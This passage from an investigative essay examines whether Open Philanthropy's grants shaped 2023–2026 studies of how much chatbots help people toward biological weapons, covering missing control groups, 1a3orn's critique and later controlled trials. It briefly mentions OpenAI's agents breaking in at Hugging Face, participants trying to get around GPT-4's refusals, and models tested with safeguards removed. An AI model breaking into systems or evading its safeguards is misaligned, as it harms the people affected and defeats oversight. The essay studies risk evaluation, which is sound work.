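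The overlap with Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence, because some of these ideas were already circulating. Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's center on biological threats, told VentureBeat that AI companies had already accepted the order's provisions on securing model weights in voluntary commitments they made to the White House months earlier. He said that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the order or aware of it, though their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it. He also complained of Politico's "conspiratorial tone", since RAND has advised policymakers for decades.

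Both investigations were about influence on policy. The October article did not discuss who began any of the five chatbot tests, and published accounts of the December one do not suggest that it did. They are relevant mainly because of Alstott, who oversaw the group of projects that included RAND's controlled study. He was promoting licensing and warning senators about biology before that study's final results appeared, which gave him a reason to hope for an alarming result. The published result was reassuring.

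### What later documents added

Later reporting supplied some of the financial details Levine would not give in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year, about four times Open Philanthropy's first grant. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors, making the original source harder to trace.

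Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One fellow, at the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls, had studied whether such controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. This is the closest the reporting on Horizon comes to the chatbot tests. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI, which supports Horizon's claim that it did not require agreement. The newspaper also quoted Matheny telling an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a coming executive action.

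In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. While serving in the White House, Matheny had hired Benjamin Buchanan from the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. In a Horizon placement, by contrast, private money can cover the salary of someone working in government. Buchanan, who helped design restrictions on chip exports to China, said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that his ties to the think tank did not show that the think tank's donors had dictated his opinions.

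The released documents are about hiring and chip policy, not biological testing. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to emails between a private foundation and SecureBio, or between Anthropic and Gryphon. Those emails are the records most likely to show who proposed a test.

Reporters have continued to trace Open Philanthropy's money in other disputes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, traced it to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Tuna has been open about wanting to influence the industry. She told Forbes India (*Change agents*) that managing AI's risks requires coordination across companies and countries, and the magazine reported that the couple's grants support research, policy advocacy and lobbying.

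### Following the citations

The most direct criticism of the biology research came in 1a3orn's November 2023 essay, *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn asked what evidence supported restrictions on open-weight models, and began with two conditions that any good argument for such restrictions would have to meet.

The "principle of substitution" is that a model must provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder achieves little if an encyclopedia explains it too. The "blocker principle" is that lacking that information must be a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium rather than understanding the physics. If knowledge were 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a perfect chatbot could remove only that 0.1%.

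1a3orn then chose a Centre for the Governance of AI paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, as a sample of the evidence behind AI policy, and followed every citation about biological risk they could find.

Some of the cited sources provided only background. Two were papers on systems that used language models to plan chemistry experiments, but human experts had built much of their own knowledge into the systems, including 17 specialized tools in one case. Another was a statement issued after a meeting held by Helena Biosecurity, part of a think tank. The statement relied mostly on government and policy documents.

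Other citations were to AI companies. The policy paper cited OpenAI for the claim that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds. The closest passage 1a3orn could find in OpenAI's report was about compounds already publicly available online, which suggested to 1a3orn that the internet was just as useful. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's account of its testing the best evidence in the set because the company directly claimed an advantage over the internet. But Anthropic published its conclusion without the data, so outsiders could not check whether its experts had spent a similar amount of time searching the internet.

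To 1a3orn, only two of the cited works looked like attempts at science on the central question. One was an overview of AI and biological misuse that reported no experiments. Its author called many of the risks "still largely speculative" and left open whether chatbots taught dangerous subjects better than search engines. The other was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group that used only the internet.

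The policy paper cited the exercise twice. It also cited the overview and the Helena statement, each of which had cited the exercise. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had used the exercise in a separate paper on catastrophic risks. A reader who counted footnotes would therefore have counted one small exercise as several sources.

Finally, 1a3orn marked which authors and organizations had received money from Open Philanthropy. They included Helena, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SecureBio, where two of the MIT paper's authors worked, and the overview's author. The essay puts the total at "at least tens of millions of dollars". The grants it lists add up to about $11 million, though two of the figures are minimums. About $9 million of that went to the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had cited the exercise but not run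 it.

1a3orn offered two explanations. The first was that Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know whether open-weight models were dangerous, but funded experiments that, through an oversight, could not answer the question, and policy writers then made too much of the results. The second was that Open Philanthropy "got what they paid for", which was research just good enough to appear in a footnote supporting a ban it already wanted. 1a3orn said the truth might lie between the two, and softened the essay's ending after readers objected.

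### The missing control group

1a3orn's most important argument was that an experiment can support a conclusion only if it could also have gone against it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that chatbots help beginners more than a search engine does. Suppose also that students using chatbots would find alarming information 95% of the time if this is true and 90% of the time if it is false, because even then the chatbots would repeat what a search would have found. An alarming result should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to about 51%.

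Now suppose that a study with a control group would find a clear advantage for chatbot users 80% of the time if one exists, and 5% of the time if not. Finding an advantage should raise the reader's confidence that one exists to about 94%, and finding none should lower it to about 17%.

1a3orn's argument is strong against anyone who cited the MIT exercise as evidence of uplift. But 1a3orn exaggerated in calling this kind of research certain to give the same result "no matter the state of the world", because the chatbots could have refused the students' requests or given useless answers. The exercise was a reasonable, if informal, test of whether safeguards worked and whether the models could give useful answers.

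1a3orn made a similar criticism of SecureBio's study of an open-weight model, which appeared while the essay was in progress. Critics pointed out that any dangerous information might have come from the public virology papers used in the extra training. On November 1, the researchers posted a revised version of the study, adding that this training had made no real difference. That may well be true, but 1a3orn objected that they had reported no experiment comparing the model with and without the training, so readers could not check the claim.

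One of the study's authors agreed in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* that a group using only Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the study did not show that current open-weight models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The team had discussed a control group beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons", but was considering whether to add one afterwards.

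This shows that the team had not overlooked the control group, which rules out the simplest form of 1a3orn's innocent explanation. The author did not say why the team left it out. The team may have lacked time or participants, or may have cared more about what happens when safeguards are removed, which the study could test without an internet-only group.

The author also explained why the team ran an experiment when its main claim was about future models. The author said policymakers often found it hard to see how a chatbot could help a non-expert, and the team thought testing the model only with experts would have made this less clear. The study was therefore partly a demonstration for policymakers, which gives some support to 1a3orn's complaint that it was closer to advocacy than science, but does not show that Open Philanthropy wanted it that way.

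The author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a chatbot can be useful even when everything it says is in a library, because it works like a cheap expert tutor. It can explain a difficult paper or suggest how to check whether an experiment has worked, as a senior student would for a beginner. The author asked the skeptics whether they would bet that language models would have roughly no effect on drug development or general biology research over the next three to ten years, and argued that anyone who refused should explain why weapons would be different.

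1a3orn answered that the same questions are innocent in almost every other setting, so a company's closed chatbot would answer most of them too. If so, restricting open-weight models would do little to stop an attacker who could phrase a question harmlessly. This is a good objection to the policy, but it mostly doesn't address the author's forecast of what the models would be able to do. Another commenter criticized the principle of substitution itself, arguing that small inconveniences stop many people, so a tool that removes them can increase a danger without revealing anything new.

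Several readers thought 1a3orn had confused present and future models. In a footnote, the policy paper's authors say they are not claiming that existing models were already too risky, or making any prediction about the next generation. 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the distinction, but pointed out that the same authors had called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. One of the paper's coauthors said the essay had made valid criticisms of the biological literature they had cited and of how strongly they had put the case.

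A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded SecureBio's work, agreed that none of the papers showed an increase in risk from current models. The employee added that people in biosecurity often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, such as realistic ways for a non-expert to obtain a virus. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secret evidence must be especially careful with the evidence they do publish, and suggested paying trusted critics to help design the studies. Secrecy can explain why biosecurity researchers sounded more certain than their papers justified, but it doesn't explain the missing control group, since a team could compare two groups' scores without publishing dangerous details, as RAND later did.

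### Funding, commissioning and bias

1a3orn's second explanation combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that Open Philanthropy funded the research, that Open Philanthropy asked for it, and that the money biased it.

| Claim about a test | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy funded it | An acknowledgment, a grant for the test, or accounts showing that a grant covered the costs | Accounts showing that someone else paid |
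| Open Philanthropy asked for it | A request from its staff that came before the researchers' own plans | Dated plans showing that the researchers already had the idea |
| Open Philanthropy's money biased it | Drafts or messages showing that the money affected the design or conclusions, or a consistent difference between funded and unfunded studies | The same faults in studies without its money, or funded studies with unwelcome results |

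1a3orn's essay is least precise about funding. In the summary, 1a3orn writes that Open Philanthropy funded "almost all the bad papers", but the evidence is mostly that Open Philanthropy had funded the authors or their employers at some point. Open Philanthropy did fund SecureBio's study, but 1a3orn connected the MIT paper to Open Philanthropy only through two authors' jobs at SecureBio.

1a3orn's search could have favored papers by Open Philanthropy grantees, because it began with the footnotes of an organization that Open Philanthropy funded, whose researchers would naturally know and cite other grantees' work. Determining whether the funding was associated with poor research also requires knowing how much of the good research it paid for, but 1a3orn knew of few better papers on the subject to use for comparison.

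The most useful comment on whether Open Philanthropy asked for the research came from a researcher who had worked for a year and a half at another organization it funded. The researcher guessed that Open Philanthropy had not asked its grantees for any work on open-weight models and biology. In the researcher's experience, even grants restricted to particular projects were for projects that the grantee had thought of, except for a set of case studies on safety standards that Holden Karnofsky had initiated.

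This is a guess about SecureBio from someone who worked elsewhere, and the exception shows that Open Philanthropy did sometimes ask for particular work. But the guess agrees with the testers' statements about who conceived the MIT exercise and SecureBio's study. Nobody in the exchange produced a request from the foundation. Such a request from a program officer, sent before Esvelt planned the exercise, would overturn this account.

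The same researcher pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where someone had written a paper arguing that knowledge was not the main obstacle to a biological weapon. 1a3orn had cited that paper and complained of finding no mention of it on the main effective altruist forums or on the institute's own website. If so, Open Philanthropy had funded both sides of the question, and readers in the AI safety community had paid attention to only one. The researcher therefore thought the problem lay more in that community's interests than in its funders. Another commenter admitted accepting the headline results without checking them, because biology was outside their field.

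Research can be biased even if the funder didn't request anything. A researcher who is already convinced that chatbots are dangerous may see an experiment as a way to illustrate the danger and feel little need for a control group, whoever pays. A researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid a result that seems likely to disappoint the donor, even if the donor would have welcomed it. A request from a funder isn't evidence of bias by itself, since the funder can ask for a fair test.

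The 2023 tests suggest that missing control groups were a common flaw in early tests of this kind, not one limited to Open Philanthropy's grantees. SecureBio's study, which Open Philanthropy paid for, had no control group using only the internet, but neither did Gryphon's work, which Anthropic probably paid for. RAND received far more from Open Philanthropy that year than SecureBio did, and its test included such a group. These are very few cases, however, and Anthropic had its own ties to the foundation.

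Open Philanthropy continued to fund RAND after its reassuring study, as well as SecureBio, whose results had been more worrying. A donor that wanted only alarming results would have had a reason to stop funding RAND.

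## Whether testing would have happened without the grants

Open Philanthropy's grants may have made the 2023 tests possible even if it never asked for one. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants, so the best available evidence comes from comparison cases. If people with no tie to the foundation ran similar tests, the grants were probably less necessary. If large grantees ran no tests, a grant was not enough on its own to produce one.

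### Tests with no known link to the foundation

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, ran one of the best-known early tests of AI misuse. Its software designed new molecules, rewarding activity on a disease target and penalizing predicted toxicity. The company's scientists reversed the penalty so that the software favored toxic molecules. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons.

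The idea came from Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the 2022 article reproduced by Ekins, reports that the laboratory invited the company to speak about how its technology could be misused. The scientists wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us". Grants from the US National Institutes of Health had supported the company's software, and the run must have cost very little because it used a server the company already owned. As far as anyone has reported, neither the money nor the initiative came from Open Philanthropy.

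Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, later listed who had got in touch. The White House contacted him in March 2022, and the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction invited him to speak that August. The FBI also telephoned. The list includes an AI risk group at MIT and a seminar on catastrophic biological risks, but they got in touch only after publication. Officials were interested in the misuse of AI months before ChatGPT existed, which makes it more likely that one of them would eventually have asked the same question about chatbots. That question is still different, because the company's scientists were experts using their own software, and nobody made the molecules.

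The closest government equivalent to the chatbot tests came from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsored the work, and LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues published it in February 2024 as *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*. In September 2023, one of them had asked Google's chatbot Bard a series of questions about using protein-design software on a virus. Bard's answers were mostly accurate but vague. When asked for tutorial videos, it gave links to real ones, but their titles and contents did not match its descriptions.

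LaLonde and colleagues estimated that Bard would save a user "at most a few hours" compared with ordinary web searches. They thought a chatbot could quickly take someone from very little knowledge to a moderate amount, but could not supply the hands-on skill laboratory work requires. They were also unimpressed by the toxic-molecule study, because no public tool they knew of let users select for toxicity and an attacker could more easily use an existing poison.

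This was a specialist's opinion of one conversation, and no second group did the same task by web search for comparison. It also wasn't fully independent of the 2023 tests. The MIT classroom exercise had appeared three months before the conversation with Bard, and LaLonde and colleagues discussed it at some length, so they might not have tried the chatbot without it.

*Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a short paper by staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), goes further in its conclusions. It concludes that chatbots "do not significantly increase the risk" of a biological weapon, because they offer only what is already on the internet. The staff reported no test of their own and cited RAND's study for this conclusion. Elsewhere in the paper, they cited NTI, Helena and the Georgetown think tank that Jason Matheny had founded. All four organizations had received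 money from Open Philanthropy. Without the foundation's grantees, the commission would have had less evidence for its conclusion.

The commission may also have had a more direct tie, because Senator Todd Young's Horizon fellow probably worked on it in 2023.

Governments became much more involved later. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes AI developers evaluating their own models for biological risk, and notes that biology received attention in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order. But the order is weak evidence of independent demand, since RAND staff had sent the White House drafts for it. The government cases make it plausible that somebody without a grant would have questioned a chatbot about biology in 2023, because MITRE did. They are much weaker evidence that the government would have paid for a controlled experiment that year.

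### Large grants that produced no test

Johns Hopkins and NTI had received about $72 million from Open Philanthropy in their main grants, roughly twice as much as the four groups that ran tests. Neither is known to have published a chatbot test in 2023.

The Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs worked on AI policy instead. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) contains their joint comments to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes its work on AI and biology as research and recommendations for policymakers.

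The size of a grant was therefore a poor guide to who would run a test. An organization's existing work was a better guide, since Johns Hopkins and NTI mostly advised governments, while Gryphon sold technical assessments and Esvelt had a laboratory and a class of students. SecureBio might still have been unable to do its study without Open Philanthropy's money, even though most organizations that received such money did nothing similar.

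Other grantees published work that made chatbots look less dangerous. RAND found no significant benefit from them in a controlled study, and the Future of Humanity Institute published a paper arguing that knowledge was not the main obstacle to a biological weapon. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports that experts, including some from OpenAI and RAND, thought current language models did not increase the risk of a biological weapon.

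*Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, an essay on the early evidence, lists the MIT exercise and a 2024 OpenAI study among the work that found some effect, and RAND's study and the commission's paper among the work that found none. Open Philanthropy had given money to at least one group on each side. RAND's study and the commission's paper should count as little more than one piece of evidence, since the commission relied on RAND.

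### OpenAI's controlled study

The OpenAI study is the most useful comparison because a company ran it on its own model and the study had a control group. OpenAI published the results in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on January 31, 2024, six days after RAND published its own. OpenAI almost certainly paid for the study. It treated the work as part of its program for tracking dangerous capabilities, and complained that such studies need a considerable budget for participants, software and security.

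OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A randomly chosen half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and lost time trying to get around its refusals.

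Each participant did five research tasks, which covered choosing a biological agent, acquiring it, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. Gryphon wrote the tasks and based each on a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete method. Participants worked alone in sessions of up to five hours, and most finished in about three. A Gryphon specialist scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores.

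| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. A researcher who makes 50 comparisons should expect two or three to have a p-value below 0.05 by luck, so the usual correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.001 for 50. OpenAI noted that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It called the result "at most a mild uplift" and inconclusive.

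With only 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also worried that the usual statistical rules guard against false alarms, when missing a real danger could be the worse mistake. But some observations were reassuring, since GPT-4 did not make people faster and detailed methods were easier to find online than the researchers had expected. They suspected that laboratory access and skill were the real obstacles.

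This is good evidence that an AI company was willing to pay for a careful test by late 2023. OpenAI must have started before RAND published its final result, since nobody could recruit, vet and test 100 people in the six days between the two publications. Eight weeks before OpenAI published, Casagrande had told senators that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison. His company was already running controlled experiments by then, and he co-wrote the OpenAI study.

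It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have had the idea without the foundation's grantees. OpenAI cited the MIT and SecureBio papers as proof that models could share dangerous information, and said a comparison with the internet was needed to show whether this mattered. It named RAND's study as the only existing comparison of this kind. Gryphon worked on both controlled studies, so ideas could easily have passed between them. Open Philanthropy had also funded Gryphon and OpenAI, though years earlier and for other purposes.

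### Uplift studies in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic continued to pay for tests of its own. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and those written with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures.

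By contrast, Claude gave no visible advantage in a pilot study that Anthropic ran in a real laboratory in 2024, using fairly basic tasks. The participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which led Anthropic to suspect that hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than many believed. The study had only eight participants, too few to establish either point.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, a RAND working paper, argued that earlier assessments had underestimated the danger. They relied on historical cases, such as a Norwegian extremist who had made explosives without formal training, and on three chatbots' answers to their questions. They concluded that the chatbots could accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from made-to-order DNA, which was close to the opposite of RAND's 2024 conclusion. They assessed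 the chatbots' instructions but did not report a trial in which novices followed them.

The next laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was by far the largest. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

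Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). Growing cells had the highest success rate of the three, at 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The people with AI also got further through most procedures. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

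The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few participants succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, still counts it among the most rigorous attempts so far to measure the risk.

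The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Sentinel Bio (a pandemic-prevention nonprofit), and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. Anthropic was a co-sponsor through the Forum. Representatives of the Forum and Sentinel Bio sat on the trial's advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Open Philanthropy is not among those funders, but many of the same people were involved. Hong and colleagues thanked staff at SecureBio and RAND. Lennart Justen, who had helped conceive SecureBio's 2023 study, was on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions. Anjali Gopal, who had also helped conceive that study and was by then at Anthropic, assisted with the trial. It would also matter who funded Sentinel Bio. The trial therefore shows that other funders would pay for this research by 2025, but not that the research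 would have developed the same way without the people Open Philanthropy had supported.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a 2026 RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues, tested AI agents (systems that can operate other software by themselves) and had no human participants. It tested seven agents, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026). The leading models picked a suitable biological tool about 80% of the time, but often failed when they had to combine several steps into a realistic project. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so the study shows little about what those models can do.

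Lee and colleagues concluded that agents could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) treats recent tests of agents as support for this concern. The Forum, an industry body, had helped pay for the laboratory trial, whose results were far more reassuring.

The table lists these studies with the earlier comparison cases. It leaves out the commission's paper, which reported no test.

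| Study | Who paid | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekins and coauthors, 2022 | US health grants for the software | Molecule generator set to seek poisons; no comparison group | Worrying |
| LaLonde and colleagues, 2024 | US intelligence director's office | Informal questions to one chatbot; no comparison group | A few hours saved at most |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Almost certainly OpenAI | 100 people; written tasks; internet-only group | Small gains, not significant |
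| Anthropic, laboratory pilot, 2024 | Presumably Anthropic | 8 people; basic laboratory tasks; internet-only group | No gain |
| Anthropic, planning trials, 2025 | Presumably Anthropic | Written plans; internet-only group | Large gains |
| Brent and McKelvey, 2025 | Not established | Historical cases and questions to three chatbots; no comparison group | Worrying |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and Packard Foundation | 153 people; laboratory tasks; internet-only group | No significant difference in the main result |
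| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | Not established | Seven AI agents; no human participants | Worrying for first steps; weak on long tasks |

### Whether funder or design predicts the result

The clearest comparisons are between studies from the same organization. RAND's study with an internet-only group had reassuring results, while its paper without one was worrying. Anthropic found large gains when people wrote plans and none when they worked in a laboratory. A difference between two Anthropic trials is hard to attribute to the funder. However, the AI models also improved between the earlier and later studies in each pair, which could explain part of the change.

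A rough count of 12 studies is consistent with this. It covers the eight in the table and four of the five 2023 tests, and leaves out OpenAI's early testing of GPT-4, which is too poorly documented to classify. Six of the seven studies without an internet-only group reached a worrying conclusion. Of the five with such a group, only Anthropic's planning trials reached one.

Past funding is less closely related to the results. Organizations that had received Open Philanthropy grants ran or helped to run seven of the 12 studies. Five of those seven had worrying results, as did two of the other five.

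If design made no difference, chance would produce a split by design at least as uneven as the one observed about 7% of the time. The equivalent figure for past funding is about 56%. Design looks like the better predictor, but the 7% rises to 24% if RAND's study of AI agents is reclassified as reassuring, which would be defensible given how often the agents failed. The calculation also assumes that the studies are independent, but several share staff, ideas and funders.

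The pattern is also unsurprising, since showing that a chatbot helps more than the internet is harder than showing that it gives dangerous information. A strong link between design and result does not rule out the funder's influence, because a donor who wanted worrying results could get them by favoring studies without control groups. To test whether Open Philanthropy did this, researchers would need the proposals it rejected as well as those it accepted.

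### How long the tests might have waited

Removing a grant might have delayed a test rather than prevented it. The expected delay is the chance that nobody else was available to run the test, multiplied by how long the delay would have been in that case. The inputs below are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

Suppose that losing a tester would have delayed testing by nine months. A testing company with government clients could probably have survived without its grant, and if it had not, an AI company could have hired a competitor. If there was a 30% chance that no substitute was available, the expected delay is 0.3 × 9, or 2.7 months. For a nonprofit that depended on its grant and did more unusual work, the chance might be 70%, which gives an expected delay of 6.3 months.

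These are averages over two very different outcomes. The company's average delay of 2.7 months combines a 70% chance of no delay with a 30% chance of a nine-month delay.

The result also depends on whether one grant disappears or all of them do. Suppose a test has two possible substitutes, each with an independent 50% chance of being unavailable. The chance that both are unavailable is 25%, so the expected delay is 25% of nine months, or 2.25 months. If both substitutes also depended on Open Philanthropy and it had made no biosecurity grants, neither would be available and the expected delay would be the full nine months. This matters in practice because the obvious substitutes for SecureBio were Gryphon and RAND.

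Doubling either input doubles the expected delay, but the chance of finding no substitute probably matters more because we know less about it. For a small nonprofit, almost any value from 10% to 90% is defensible, which with a nine-month wait gives an expected delay of anywhere from 0.9 to 8.1 months. The dates of other tests give some idea of the wait. OpenAI published its study about three months after SecureBio's and eight months after the MIT exercise. If the chance is fixed at 50%, a wait of three to nine months gives an expected delay of only 1.5 to 4.5 months. That range would be wider if OpenAI would not have run its study without the earlier papers.

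The models were improving quickly, as Casagrande had pointed out, so even a short delay could have changed what the testers found. If a lack of grants had delayed testing by nine months, the first published results might have been more alarming than they were.

Besides the testers' income and contracts, the most useful records on SecureBio would be any offers or refusals of funding from other donors. For Gryphon's test, Anthropic's correspondence from early 2023 would show whether the company had considered hiring anyone else.
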